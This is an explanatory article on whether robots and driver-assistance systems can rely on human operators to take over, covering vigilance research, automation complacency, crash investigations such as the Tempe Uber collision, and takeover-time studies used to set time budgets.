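# Can a robot count on a person to take over? Attention limits and takeover in shared control

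## What taking over a robot asks of a person

In shared control, a person and a robot's software both steer the robot, at the same time or in turns. This arrangement suits work that software can do most of the time but not always. Driver-assisted cars depend on it, as do many drones, delivery robots and robot arms. Matsumoto and Riek (2022) describe less familiar cases in *Shared Control in Human Robot Teaming*: a marine biologist who inspects coral through an underwater vehicle, a health worker who examines a distant patient through a mobile robot, and a disabled person who eats with the help of a robot arm on a wheelchair. The operator is the person the robot relies on, who may be on board, nearby or far away. In a takeover, control passes from the software to the operator.

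One night in February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, at nearly 75 miles per hour (120 km/h). Its BlueCruise system was steering and holding the speed, which left the driver's hands free. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the middle of three lanes. The Ford's driver was looking for a charging station. According to Jalopnik's *Drivers Behind The Wheel Of Two Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes*, his eyes were on the centre screen seconds before the impact. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that investigators found no evidence that he or the car's automated systems tried to slow or swerve. The collision killed the Honda's driver.

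The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, covers this crash and one other in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*. It notes that with this kind of system, the driver is still responsible for detecting hazards. At least one person was able to do that on the night of the crash. A witness told the NTSB that she came upon the same stopped Honda, changed lanes to avoid it, and then, in her rear-view mirror, saw the other car hit it.

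### Three jobs

The Ford's driver was supposed to be supervising, which means watching continuously and noticing the software's errors unaided. These include silent failures, which are errors that occur without a takeover request (a robot's signal for its operator to take control). For example, the software will not issue a takeover request for an obstacle it has not recognised.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is the best-known current example. It changes lanes and makes turns on city streets, and version 15 began to reach customers in November 2026. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) notes that the driver must still watch the road at all times. At 120 km/h a car covers 33 metres each second and needs about 70 metres to stop under hard braking (8 m/s²). A driver who first sees a stationary car 100 metres ahead therefore has 0.9 seconds to start braking to avoid hitting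 it, and one who sees it at 140 metres has 2.1 seconds.

An operator on standby may rest, read or answer messages, but must take over on request. In December 2025 China cleared its first two car models for this kind of use in limited areas of Chongqing and Beijing, one from Changan and one from BAIC's Arcfox brand. An official explains in China Daily's *L3 autonomous driving takes to city streets* (2026) that the driver need not monitor the road continuously and only has to respond when the system requests it. The car must therefore keep driving safely while the person gets ready. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who works on automated driving, says in TimesLIVE's *Carmakers advance ‘eyes-off’ driving as safety and liability concerns grow* (2026) that this takes "minimum 6 seconds, probably much more". At 95 km/h, the speed to which Germany has cleared Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a car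 travels about 160 metres in six seconds.

Few people do the standby job today. BMW is dropping its system from the 7 Series this year, and analysts expect Mercedes-Benz to do the same with two models, according to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), which cites high cost, narrow operating conditions and weak demand. Supervision is much more common. Chinese ministry figures in Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* put supervised driving assistance at 70.5 per cent of passenger vehicles.

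An operator can also answer questions while the robot waits. In remote assistance, a distant person supplies information or suggests a route, and the software stays in control of the driving. Waymo's robotaxis work this way. For example, when a car meets an unusual pattern of traffic cones at a construction site, it sends a question to an agent, who looks through its cameras, rewinds the footage if necessary, and replies (Waymo, 2024). The agents do not monitor cars between questions. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, probably too few to monitor them all.

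How quickly a remote operator must respond depends on where the robotaxi is. If it is standing safely beside traffic cones, it can wait tens of seconds, perhaps minutes, though the wait will annoy the passenger and block some traffic. There is less time if it is in a live lane. Waymo gives a median one-way network delay of 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 to those abroad, but that leaves out the time a person needs to look and decide.

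The deadline in each job depends on how long the software can keep the robot safe after trouble starts. This time budget runs from the takeover request, or the first visible sign of trouble, to the moment the person's control is needed. Outside road traffic, for example, a tracked robot searching a collapsed building can usually stop where it is, whereas a drone can hover only while its battery lasts. A long budget does not make the job easy. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, describe plant workers at Fukushima who, after brief training, spent hours in protective suits driving robots while radiation alarms went off.

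### The driving-automation levels

Much of the debate about road vehicles uses the six levels of automation, from 0 to 5, in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE International. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver supervises and must take over "immediately" when required. BlueCruise and Tesla's system are at this level. At Level 3, the system does all the driving within set conditions, and a standby operator takes over on request. The car must give the operator at least several seconds to do so. At Level 4, the system also handles its own failures, so nobody needs to intervene, and any human help is either remote assistance or optional.

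SAE International requires a Level 2 driver to monitor the driving without waiting for an alarm, while a Level 3 operator need only be receptive to takeover requests and obvious faults such as a tyre blow-out. Receptivity is like being able to hear a fire alarm without monitoring it. A Level 3 operator is not expected to notice a less obvious fault, such as the glass dropping out of a side mirror.

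The levels describe how duties are divided, and SAE International states that a "role" means the expected role. A driver who ignores the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver, so a Level 2 label is not evidence that anyone is watching. Gerber, Schroeter and Ho (2023), in *A human factors perspective on how to keep SAE Level 3*, object that the terminology leaves out what a person needs to make the transition safely.

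People can also be more cautious than the role requires. In *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues put eight Dutch driving assessors, one at a time, in the back of a modified Renault Espace, behind a dummy steering wheel and a screen showing the road ahead. A hidden professional drove the car through real traffic jams, and the assessors knew that the Level 3 system was simulated. They were free to look away, but they mostly kept watching the road and sometimes took control before any takeover request. These were experts on a short drive with an experimenter beside them, and a commuter who has owned the car for six months may well behave differently.

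### The stages of a takeover

A driver on standby is typing on a laptop when the car approaches a crash where police are sending traffic off at the next exit. The car issues a takeover request, and several things must now happen.

The driver needs attention to perceive the signal. Attention is the limited capacity to take in and process some things at the expense of others, and a loud tone can capture it. A supervisor has no tone to rely on and needs vigilance, the ability to keep detecting rare signals over a long period. Vigilance tends to fall during a session.

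Next the driver drops the other task, first mentally and then physically, for example by abandoning a half-written sentence and then putting down the laptop. How hard this is depends on workload, which is how much of a person's mental capacity current tasks use. Matsumoto and Riek stress that people can process only so much information and attend to only so many channels at once. A demanding task therefore leaves little capacity for a new one.

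The driver then rebuilds situation awareness, which is knowing what is around the robot, what it means and what will happen next. Here that includes the police officer's gestures, the closed lanes, and the lorry in the right-hand mirror that is about to move across. In the Dutch study the assessors wanted to survey their surroundings immediately and to know why the request had come, which a bare "take over" does not explain.

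Once the driver has some understanding of the scene, they must choose an action, such as braking, joining the queue for the exit or pulling onto the shoulder. A driver who has done everything right so far can still fail at this step. Inagaki (2018), in *レベル 3 の自動運転* ("Level 3 automated driving"), observes that a request is based on the assumption that the driver will perceive it promptly, understand the situation correctly and take control. If the driver notices the request but is still deciding what to do when the time limit passes, and the system then switches itself off, neither the driver nor the system is controlling the car.

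The driver must also move their hands and feet to the controls and then act. Takeover time runs from the signal to the driver's first deliberate input. After that, the driver still has to stabilise the car, holding speed and lane while their attention recovers. One on-road study in the review by Bazilinskyy and colleagues found that visual attention to the road ahead took at least 15 seconds to return to the level of ordinary manual driving.

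In practice these stages overlap. A startled driver may grab the wheel before understanding anything, so an early touch is weak evidence that the driver is in command of the situation. Which stage is hardest also depends on the job. A supervisor who really is watching already understands most of the scene, and the hard part is realising that the software is wrong. A remote assistant only has to click or draw a path, but starts with no knowledge of the scene and sees it through cameras. On the robots that Chiou and colleagues study, both the operator and the software can switch the control mode, and in their physical experiment the two sometimes competed for control.

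### Present, able and willing

An operator is available if they can respond adequately within the time budget. Availability depends on the situation as well as the person, since the same driver may be available for a request with a ten-second budget and unavailable for one with three seconds. SAE International's definition of the Level 3 operator, which FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025) reproduces, presupposes someone "properly qualified and able" as well as receptive. Qualification, ability and receptiveness are separate conditions, and a robot may have to check them by different means.

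The simplest requirement is that someone is present, either a driver in the driver's seat or an agent at the remote desk with a working connection. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that several robotaxi companies said their cars often stop by themselves, typically at the roadside, when they cannot reach a helper in time.

An operator who is present may still be unable to act. In the second BlueCruise crash, in Philadelphia, the driver was in her seat, but the NTSB attributes her failure to respond to impairment from alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and to distraction, probably by a phone. Tesla has advertised its supervised system with a 93-year-old owner, but a lawyer interviewed in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) argues that the people who would gain most from such a car are often the least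 able to supervise it. The argument is persuasive for people who buy the car because of poor sight or memory. Age alone is a poorer guide to whether someone can supervise. A meta-analysis of 129 studies, cited by Bazilinskyy and colleagues, found no consistent effect of age on how quickly people respond to takeover requests. However, those people were responding to a signal, and a supervisor often gets none.

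Willingness is the easiest condition to overlook. An operator who is present, sober and skilled may still not take over because they trust the software. The NTSB found that overreliance on automation contributed to both Ford crashes. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* reports that Chinese investigators reached a similar conclusion about a crash in Jiangxi Province in October 2025. A Changan car in assisted mode hit a broken-down lorry, killing a family of three, after the driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds.

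A person can answer promptly and willingly and still be wrong. According to Senator Markey's office, a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. Waymo had assured the senator that its software can reject bad advice, but it did not do so in this case.

### The probability of an adequate response

The safety engineer Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the thing to judge is whether a robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe in combination. The point holds for every arrangement described here. Each one depends on a probability, which can be written as

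p = P(the response is adequate and T ≤ B),

where T is the time the operator takes to respond and B is the time budget. The chain behind p is only as good as the product of its links. Suppose, with invented figures, that the operator is present for 98 per cent of requests, notices and heeds 95 per cent of those, and then responds adequately within the budget in 95 per cent of the cases that remain. Each figure sounds respectable, yet p is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.88, and roughly one request in nine gets no adequate response.

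Whether 0.88 is good enough depends on how often the robot needs help and on its fallback, which is what it does by itself when no adequate response comes. With one request in every ten hours of operation, this operator would fail to respond adequately about once in 86 hours. That failure means a late parcel if a delivery robot waits on the pavement, but a vehicle with nobody driving it if a car simply hands back the controls at motorway speed. The problem is therefore to determine how likely an adequate response is to arrive in time and which design choices that probability can justify.

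## Will a supervising person notice trouble?

A supervisor cannot correct an error without noticing it, so the probability of an adequate response is at most the probability of detection. People are poor at detection, and the problem is much older than driver assistance. During the Second World War, radar observers on British aircraft searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, yet they missed more and more of the blips on their screens as a flight went on. According to the US National Academies chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated it in the laboratory.

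### The clock test

In Mackworth's Clock Test, published in 1948, a pointer moved around a blank dial one step each second. Occasionally it jumped two steps, and the observer had to press a button when they saw this. A session lasted two hours, with about 12 double jumps per half-hour, according to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*. Roughly one movement in 150 was therefore a double jump.

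Observers missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 26 per cent in the second, 27 per cent in the third and 28 per cent in the fourth. Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement, and many later experiments reproduced it. In the work covered by *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. Under very demanding conditions, it can start within the first few minutes.

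Mackworth also tried to prevent the decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports that a half-hour break, a telephone call, or telling observers how well they were doing could reduce or remove it. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect, which suggests that telling drivers in an owner's manual to stay alert may not work either.

### What declines, and why

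An observer may miss a signal because it looked no different from the background, or because it looked only slightly odd and the observer decided not to report it. Signal detection theory separates these cases. It defines sensitivity, written d′, as

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the proportion of signals the observer reports, F is the proportion of non-signals the observer reports by mistake, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The criterion is the amount of evidence the observer demands before reporting anything.

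An observer who begins a watch with H = 0.84 and F = 0.05 has a d′ of about 2.6. Later, H falls to 0.74. If F has also fallen, to 0.023, d′ is still 2.6, and the observer has only become more reluctant to report. If F is still 0.05, d′ has dropped to 2.3, and the observer has become worse at telling signals from non-signals.

In 1963, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found a stricter criterion and no loss of sensitivity, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found a clear loss of sensitivity. Some researchers suggested that the results differed because sensitivity falls mainly when events come quickly.

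Harry Jerison and R. M. Pickett, also in 1963, raised another possibility, that the observer may stop attending to the display for a while. If the observer above daydreams for 12 per cent of the watch, H falls from 0.84 to 0.74 and F from 0.05 to 0.044. The formula then gives a d′ of about 2.35. This looks like a loss of sensitivity, although the observer was just as sensitive as before while attending. *The vigilance decrement* treats such lapses as one reason to doubt many reported losses of sensitivity. The low false-alarm rates in many studies are another, because a rate already close to zero can hardly fall further.

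A reluctant supervisor sees the car drift towards the lane line but waits to see whether it will correct itself, while one whose mind has wandered doesn't notice the drift. A designer can use an alert to bring back the distracted supervisor's attention, but the reluctant one needs to know that an unnecessary intervention does little harm.

Researchers also disagree about what causes the lapses. One account holds that sustained watching is hard work and uses up mental resources faster than the observer can replace them. Several findings support it. People report high workload and stress after vigilance tasks, and blood flow in the brain tends to fall along with performance. Detection is worse when events come faster, even if the proportion that are signals stays the same. It is also worse when events come at irregular intervals, because observers can't predict when they can rest. Arthur Fisk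 and Walter Schneider found that the decrement disappeared once hundreds of practice trials had made a task automatic, whereas boredom alone should have made performance worse.

The rival account is that the work is dull, so the mind drifts. This would explain why a telephone call can restore performance even though it provides little rest. It also fits experiments by Jack Adams and colleagues, who had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources at once, sometimes for several hours. Performance declined little or not at all, whereas it should have declined steeply if the work exhausted the observers. David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek later combined the two accounts, proposing that the amount of attention stays about constant but people become less able to keep it on the task, and more of it goes to unrelated thoughts. This seems the most plausible reading, though it is hard to test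 because nobody can measure "resources" directly.

### Does the laboratory exaggerate?

Some critics doubt that the decrement matters much outside the laboratory. Peter Hancock, a human-factors psychologist, argued in 2013 that it is largely a product of the artificial displays that experimenters and designers impose on people. A volunteer who stares at a pointer for two hours has no stake in the result and no control over the task, whereas a working lookout can move about, talk, and decide where to look next. A lorry stopped across a motorway is also much easier to see than a double jump of the pointer, and *Vigilance and Target Detection* confirms that stronger and longer-lasting signals make detection better and more stable.

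Radar observers' detection declined in the field before anyone reproduced the decline in a laboratory. People whose detection doesn't decline may still detect signals poorly. Adams's observers performed at a steady level for hours but missed signals throughout. Signals are also more common in the laboratory than in real work. Typical vigilance experiments present about 30 an hour, whereas a driver-assistance system may go for weeks without a serious error, and people detect rare signals less reliably than frequent ones. Laboratory work may therefore overstate how quickly a supervisor gets worse and understate how many failures the supervisor misses, which matters more to a designer.

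### Too much to do, or too little

Supervisors can miss trouble when their workload is too high or too low. In overload, the operator's tasks need more attention than the operator has, as can happen when one person supervises many robots. In underload, so little happens that the operator's attention goes elsewhere. Supervisors of reliable software can go from underload to overload within seconds. A driver, for example, may have nothing to do for forty minutes and then need to brake, steer and check a mirror at once.

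The kind of work matters as well as the amount. Christopher Wickens's influential multiple resource theory holds that two tasks interfere more when they use the same sense, the same type of information (spatial or verbal) or the same stage of processing. For example, sharp vision covers only about two degrees, roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length, so a driver can't inspect the road while reading a message but can while listening to one. Listening still interferes somewhat, because understanding speech and judging traffic both take thought, and a driver deep in conversation can look straight at a hazard without noticing it.

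Sound also reaches people who are looking the wrong way. People tend to detect signals better and more steadily when listening than when watching. When observers in experiments could not look away from a display, their visual detection rose to the level of auditory detection. This suggests that much of the weakness of visual monitoring comes from people looking away.

Extra work can keep a bored observer engaged, but the useful amount appears to be small. Michel Loeb and colleagues found that added mental demand helped only up to a fairly low level. Beyond that, performance fell and the decline over time returned. In an experiment by Jerison, the performance of observers who had to watch three displays at once began to decline from the first signal.

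### Trust in a machine that usually works

Staying alert while supervising automation is hard, partly because the work is dull and partly because the operator learns that the software is usually right. Automation complacency is inadequate monitoring that develops because the system rarely fails.

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh demonstrated complacency in 1993 with a simplified flight simulator. Participants did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges, and they had to catch any faults it missed. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. Those with constant reliability caught about a third of the automation's failures, compared with about 82 per cent for the others. When participants only had to watch the gauges, the problem largely disappeared.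 Complacency therefore seems to require both automation with consistent reliability and another task that needs attention.

Paying less attention to an automated task that has never failed is not obviously irrational, since an operator with several tasks should give more attention to the ones that more often need it. But experience is a poor guide to rare failures. After 300 trips without trouble, a driver can be 95 per cent confident only that the software fails on fewer than about one trip in 100. A commuter would reach 300 trips in about seven months and would probably feel far more certain of the software than that record justifies.

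In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, argued that designers automate a task because they regard people as unreliable, then leave people with the parts the designers could not work out how to automate. The operator must also check that the automation is working properly, even though it was installed because it does the job better than the operator. Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge doubted that even a highly motivated person could keep watching for more than about half an hour when little happens.

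Taking over is also harder for someone who has only been watching. Bainbridge observed that manual skills deteriorate without use, and that an operator needs time to understand what the process is doing. Some operators of manually controlled plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift for this reason. The most successful automation may require the greatest investment in operator training, because it so rarely needs help that its operators get almost no practice.

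Later experiments support much of this. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make decisions with the help of an automated adviser, which then failed. Those who had worked under full automation took longer to recover and understood the situation less well than those who had worked manually. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. It was less severe at intermediate levels of automation, which kept the person involved in the decision. Some skills also decay more than others. When Stephen Casner and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator in 2014, the pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and working out what had gone wrong.

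### People watching robots

Most of this evidence comes from dials and cockpits. Two studies from 2026 observed people supervising mobile robots.

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), Jiang, Sikka and colleagues asked 27 staff and students to oversee a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven had some background in robotics or AI, and five were experienced. Everyone saw the same recorded run, in which the robot eventually got stuck or took a poor route. Each participant could step in once per tunnel by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to drive to. The researchers then simulated what the robot would have done next.

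Novices stepped in earliest, often before the robot could recover on its own. Their help did not significantly increase the area the robot explored compared with leaving it alone, but help from intermediate and experienced operators did. In one tunnel, novices and intermediates sent the robot into a narrow passage without recognising the danger. Yet novices were about as confident as experienced operators, rating their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 compared with 6.8.

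In the third tunnel, the robot chose a long tunnel that it had already covered over a short unexplored one, but it did not stall. Few people noticed this choice, which was the closest the experiment came to a silent failure. The robot did better alone than with human help, but most participants, especially novices, said they would rather it asked for help.

The study is small, and its statistics probably overstate the certainty of the differences between groups, because the analysis treated four runs by the same person as independent. The participants also knew they were there to intervene, and the tunnels gave them frequent reasons to do so. The results are therefore evidence about how people judge trouble, but they provide little evidence about how well people stay alert for it.

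In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) studied where supervisors look. Twelve novices each watched eight minutes of recorded video from two household robots, with three camera views per robot, while an eye tracker followed their gaze. They then replayed some of their gaze shifts and explained them. Participants tended to shift their gaze to a robot that was handling objects or carrying out a purposeful action. They glanced at driving or idle robots less often than the time robots spent in those states would predict.

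The participants partly agreed on which actions drew their attention. Their agreement was 0.24 overall, and 0.54 to 0.70 among people who watched the same setting, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). During the replay, some discovered that they habitually stopped paying attention when a scene became predictable. One participant described getting bored when a robot was stuck and looking back when it seemed to have found something new.

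This is a concern for a fleet operator, because a robot that has stopped moving may be the one that needs help. But Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether anyone missed a failure. They also asked participants to talk to the robots throughout to stay engaged, which may have changed where participants looked. Their profile is based on eight minutes of video, so it is at most a starting point for designing a display.

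### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving software, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The account below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

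| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Had just looked down towards the centre console |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other", often assuming that the object was stationary | Kept looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Kept looking down |
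| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the lane and planned to steer around her | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an imminent collision and held back braking for one second | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Eyes on the road |
| 0.02 | Handed over control when the operator turned the wheel, at 39 mph (63 km/h) | Began to steer left |

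The software discarded an object's movement history each time it reclassified the object, so it repeatedly lost track of where the woman was heading. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

The operator's phone streamed a television programme throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the console, once for 26.5 seconds continuously. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

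Uber had assumed an attentive operator. Its engineers feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily, so they programmed the one-second pause to give the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take control. The car did not alert the operator when the pause began. If, after the pause, the maximum permitted braking could not prevent a collision, the software would not brake hard even to soften the impact. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking for times when Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other.

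The operator chose to watch television at the wheel, whereas the lapses of Mackworth's observers were involuntary. The NTSB nevertheless described her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. She had completed this route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's test cars had covered it about 50,000 times. Uber seldom reviewed the footage from its operator-facing cameras, but it still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules in the eleven months to February 2018. Finding that many cases with so few checks gave Uber good reason, before the crash, to doubt that its operators would stay attentive.

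### What helps

Breaks have the best experimental support. Mackworth's half-hour rest helped, and in a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced missed signals and the slowing of responses. The tasks were simple, however, and it is uncertain how far the benefit carries over to traffic. Breaks are easier to arrange at a remote desk, where a colleague can take over, than in a moving car with one occupant.

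At least half the decrement usually occurs within 15 minutes, so changing supervisors every two hours does little to prevent it, which is a reason for shorter spells of watching. Very short spells also have a drawback, because each new supervisor has to build up situation awareness again. The plant operators Bainbridge described arrived early to do this.

The evidence for active tasks is more mixed. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, ten minutes of manual control in the middle of a session improved people's later detection of automation failures. This suggests that supervisors should regularly do the job themselves, which would also help preserve their skills. But an added task can do harm if it makes supervisors look away from what they are monitoring. Uber's operators had to record unusual events on a tablet, and the NTSB noted that this occasionally required them to look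 away from the road.

Two people supervising the same robot do not miss failures independently, because both watch the same uneventful scene, trust the same software and may rely on each other. If their misses were independent and each person missed 30 per cent of failures, together they would miss only 9 per cent. Linda Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that two-person crews in a flight simulation were no better than individuals at avoiding errors caused by trust in automation.

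Uber put two people in each car until autumn 2017, when it switched to one so that it could run more cars. The NTSB concluded that this removed a safeguard, since a second person might spot a hazard and would remind the driver of their duties. The judgement is reasonable but rests on one crash, with no comparison. After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car, began monitoring operators' attentiveness in real time and cut its top test speed from 45 to 25 mph, so its later record can't be used to tell which change mattered.

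A safeguard that does not depend on anyone noticing trouble may help more than any of these measures. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its standard emergency braking switched on and no response from the driver. The car avoided her in 17, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h). The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so real results would probably be somewhat worse.

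## Setting the time allowed for a takeover

A designer has to decide how early the robot should request a takeover. To ask earlier, the robot must recognise the problem earlier. At 120 km/h, a car must identify the problem 167 metres ahead to give the driver five seconds, and 333 metres ahead to give ten. Almost all measurements of how long people need to take over come from driving, and most of those were made in simulators.

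### How long people take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies yielded 520 mean takeover times, each the average for one group under one set of conditions. These means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. Much of the range reflects what the experimenters asked people to do. Participants who had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average, while those whose takeover request started a 60-second countdown took nearly 20.

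To isolate causes, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same study.

| What differed | Change in mean takeover time | Studies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| A longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s | Six or more |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s | Six or more |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert with no other task | +1.19 s | Four or five |
| Other traffic instead of none | +0.49 s | Four or five |
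| A visual task with the hands free instead of no task | +0.29 s | Six or more |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s | Four or five |
| A takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s | Six or more |
| The second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | Six or more |
| A sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request | −1.41 s | Four or five |

Holding a phone delays a driver's takeover much more than using a mounted screen does, because the driver must put the phone down before steering. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise against handheld tasks wherever a takeover might be urgent, and suggest a mounted screen instead.

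The directions of these effects are more dependable than their sizes. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all 520 means to account for several conditions at once. Their baseline was an urgent takeover from Level 3 automation, with an audible request, a hands-free visual task and no other road users to consider, and it took 2.15 seconds. Using a handheld device raised that to 2.71 seconds, less than half the 1.33-second increase in the table. Removing the sound raised the time from the baseline to 2.66 seconds.

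Drivers tend to respond more slowly when they have more time. In the model, the baseline driver took 2.15 seconds in an urgent situation, 2.75 in a moderately urgent one and 3.43 when there was no hurry. Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers who have time use it to check the mirrors or adjust the seat, so a slow response may reflect a choice rather than a limit on how fast they can respond. The response time T therefore depends on the budget B in the probability of an adequate response, P(T ≤ B). A designer who measures T with a twenty-second budget can't assume that the same times would apply with a budget of six.

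Practice also affects takeover time. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so many of the published means include second and third attempts. A commuter who gets a first takeover request after four months of driving is more like a participant on the first trial, and will probably take over more slowly than the published average.

### From an average to a budget

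A budget equal to the average takeover time would fail a large share of drivers. Takeover times are typically right-skewed, meaning that most people respond fairly quickly and a minority take much longer. One convenient description is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a normal curve. If the times have mean m and standard deviation s, then

σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²), μ = ln m − σ²/2, and P(T > B) = 1 − Φ((ln B − μ)/σ),

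where Φ gives the proportion of a standard normal curve that lies below a value.

Suppose, for example, that m is 3 seconds and s is 1.5 seconds. Then σ is about 0.47 and μ about 0.99, and about 41 per cent of drivers take longer than the 3-second mean. The values of m and s are invented, but the shape of the distribution is realistic because its mean is about 1.12 times its median. Zhang and colleagues found about the same ratio in the 14 studies that reported both.

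Suppose also that 2 per cent of requests get no response because the operator is asleep, ill or out of the seat. If q is that share, the probability of failure is q + (1 − q) × P(T > B).

| Time budget | Late, among people who respond | Late or no response | Distance covered at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 9% | 11% | 167 m |
| 7 s | 2% | 4% | 233 m |
| 10 s | 0.3% | 2.3% | 333 m |
| 15 s | 0.01% | 2.0% | 500 m |

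Lengthening the time budget from five to ten seconds prevents most of the failures. Lengthening it from ten to fifteen prevents almost none, because nearly all the remaining failures involve people who would not respond even within a minute. It also requires the car's sensors to reach another 167 metres ahead. No time budget can bring the total failure rate below 2 per cent. To do better, the designer has to find out beforehand whether the operator is available, or give the robot a fallback that works without one.

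The published averages give little information about this group. Zhang and colleagues note that some participants never reacted, and that the reported means exclude them. They also warn that their results can't establish what time budget is safe, because crashes come from the extremes of the distribution. Those extremes are hard to estimate. If the standard deviation in the example were 2 seconds instead of 1.5, the share of responders who need more than ten seconds would rise from 0.3 to 1.1 per cent. Many experiments have about 20 participants, which is too few to tell those two cases apart.

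### Time to finish the manoeuvre

Researchers often stop the clock on takeover time when the driver turns the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10 per cent of the way. The driver must then complete the manoeuvre. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, therefore define the budget as a sum:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer.

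The buffer allows for errors in the prediction and keeps the driver from having to rush. In the 100 articles that Liang and colleagues reviewed, seven seconds was a common time budget for distracted drivers, although some experimenters found it too short for people to understand the scene. Recommended budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. When they subtracted the typical takeover time from each recommended budget, the buffer averaged 6.00 seconds and the takeover time 2.65 seconds. The six-second buffer is an average of recommendations from teams that disagreed about what counts as a good takeover, so nobody has shown that it is best.

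One experiment in the review tested buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, and 4 seconds was the shortest that met the experimenters' limit on collisions. In the illustration, a seven-second budget would leave 41 per cent of responders too little time to finish, because they take more than three seconds to respond. Adding six seconds to the mean gives a budget of nine seconds, but about 9 per cent of responders would still have less than four seconds left. Basing the budget on a slow responder is safer. Since 95 per cent of responders begin to act within 5.8 seconds, adding a four-second buffer gives a budget of 9.8 seconds. Covering 99 per cent would take about 12 seconds.

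A budget can also be too long. Liang and colleagues propose that outcomes improve as the budget grows, reach a peak and then slowly get worse. A driver who sees an empty road may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it, and long handovers are inefficient and can be uncomfortable. But safety stays about level past the peak, and the curve is a hypothesis that they recommend testing. The evidence behind it is mixed. One study found seven seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h, while older participants in another preferred 45 seconds to 15. A designer who is unsure should choose the longer budget, because one that is too short can cause a crash, while one that is too long mostly causes annoyance unless drivers learn to disregard requests.

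### Judging how well people take over

People who respond quickly may still take over badly. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which people under time pressure or high mental workload responded fast but braked or steered dangerously hard. Researchers therefore also measure the quality of the takeover, though Liang and colleagues found 38 different indicators in use and no agreed standard.

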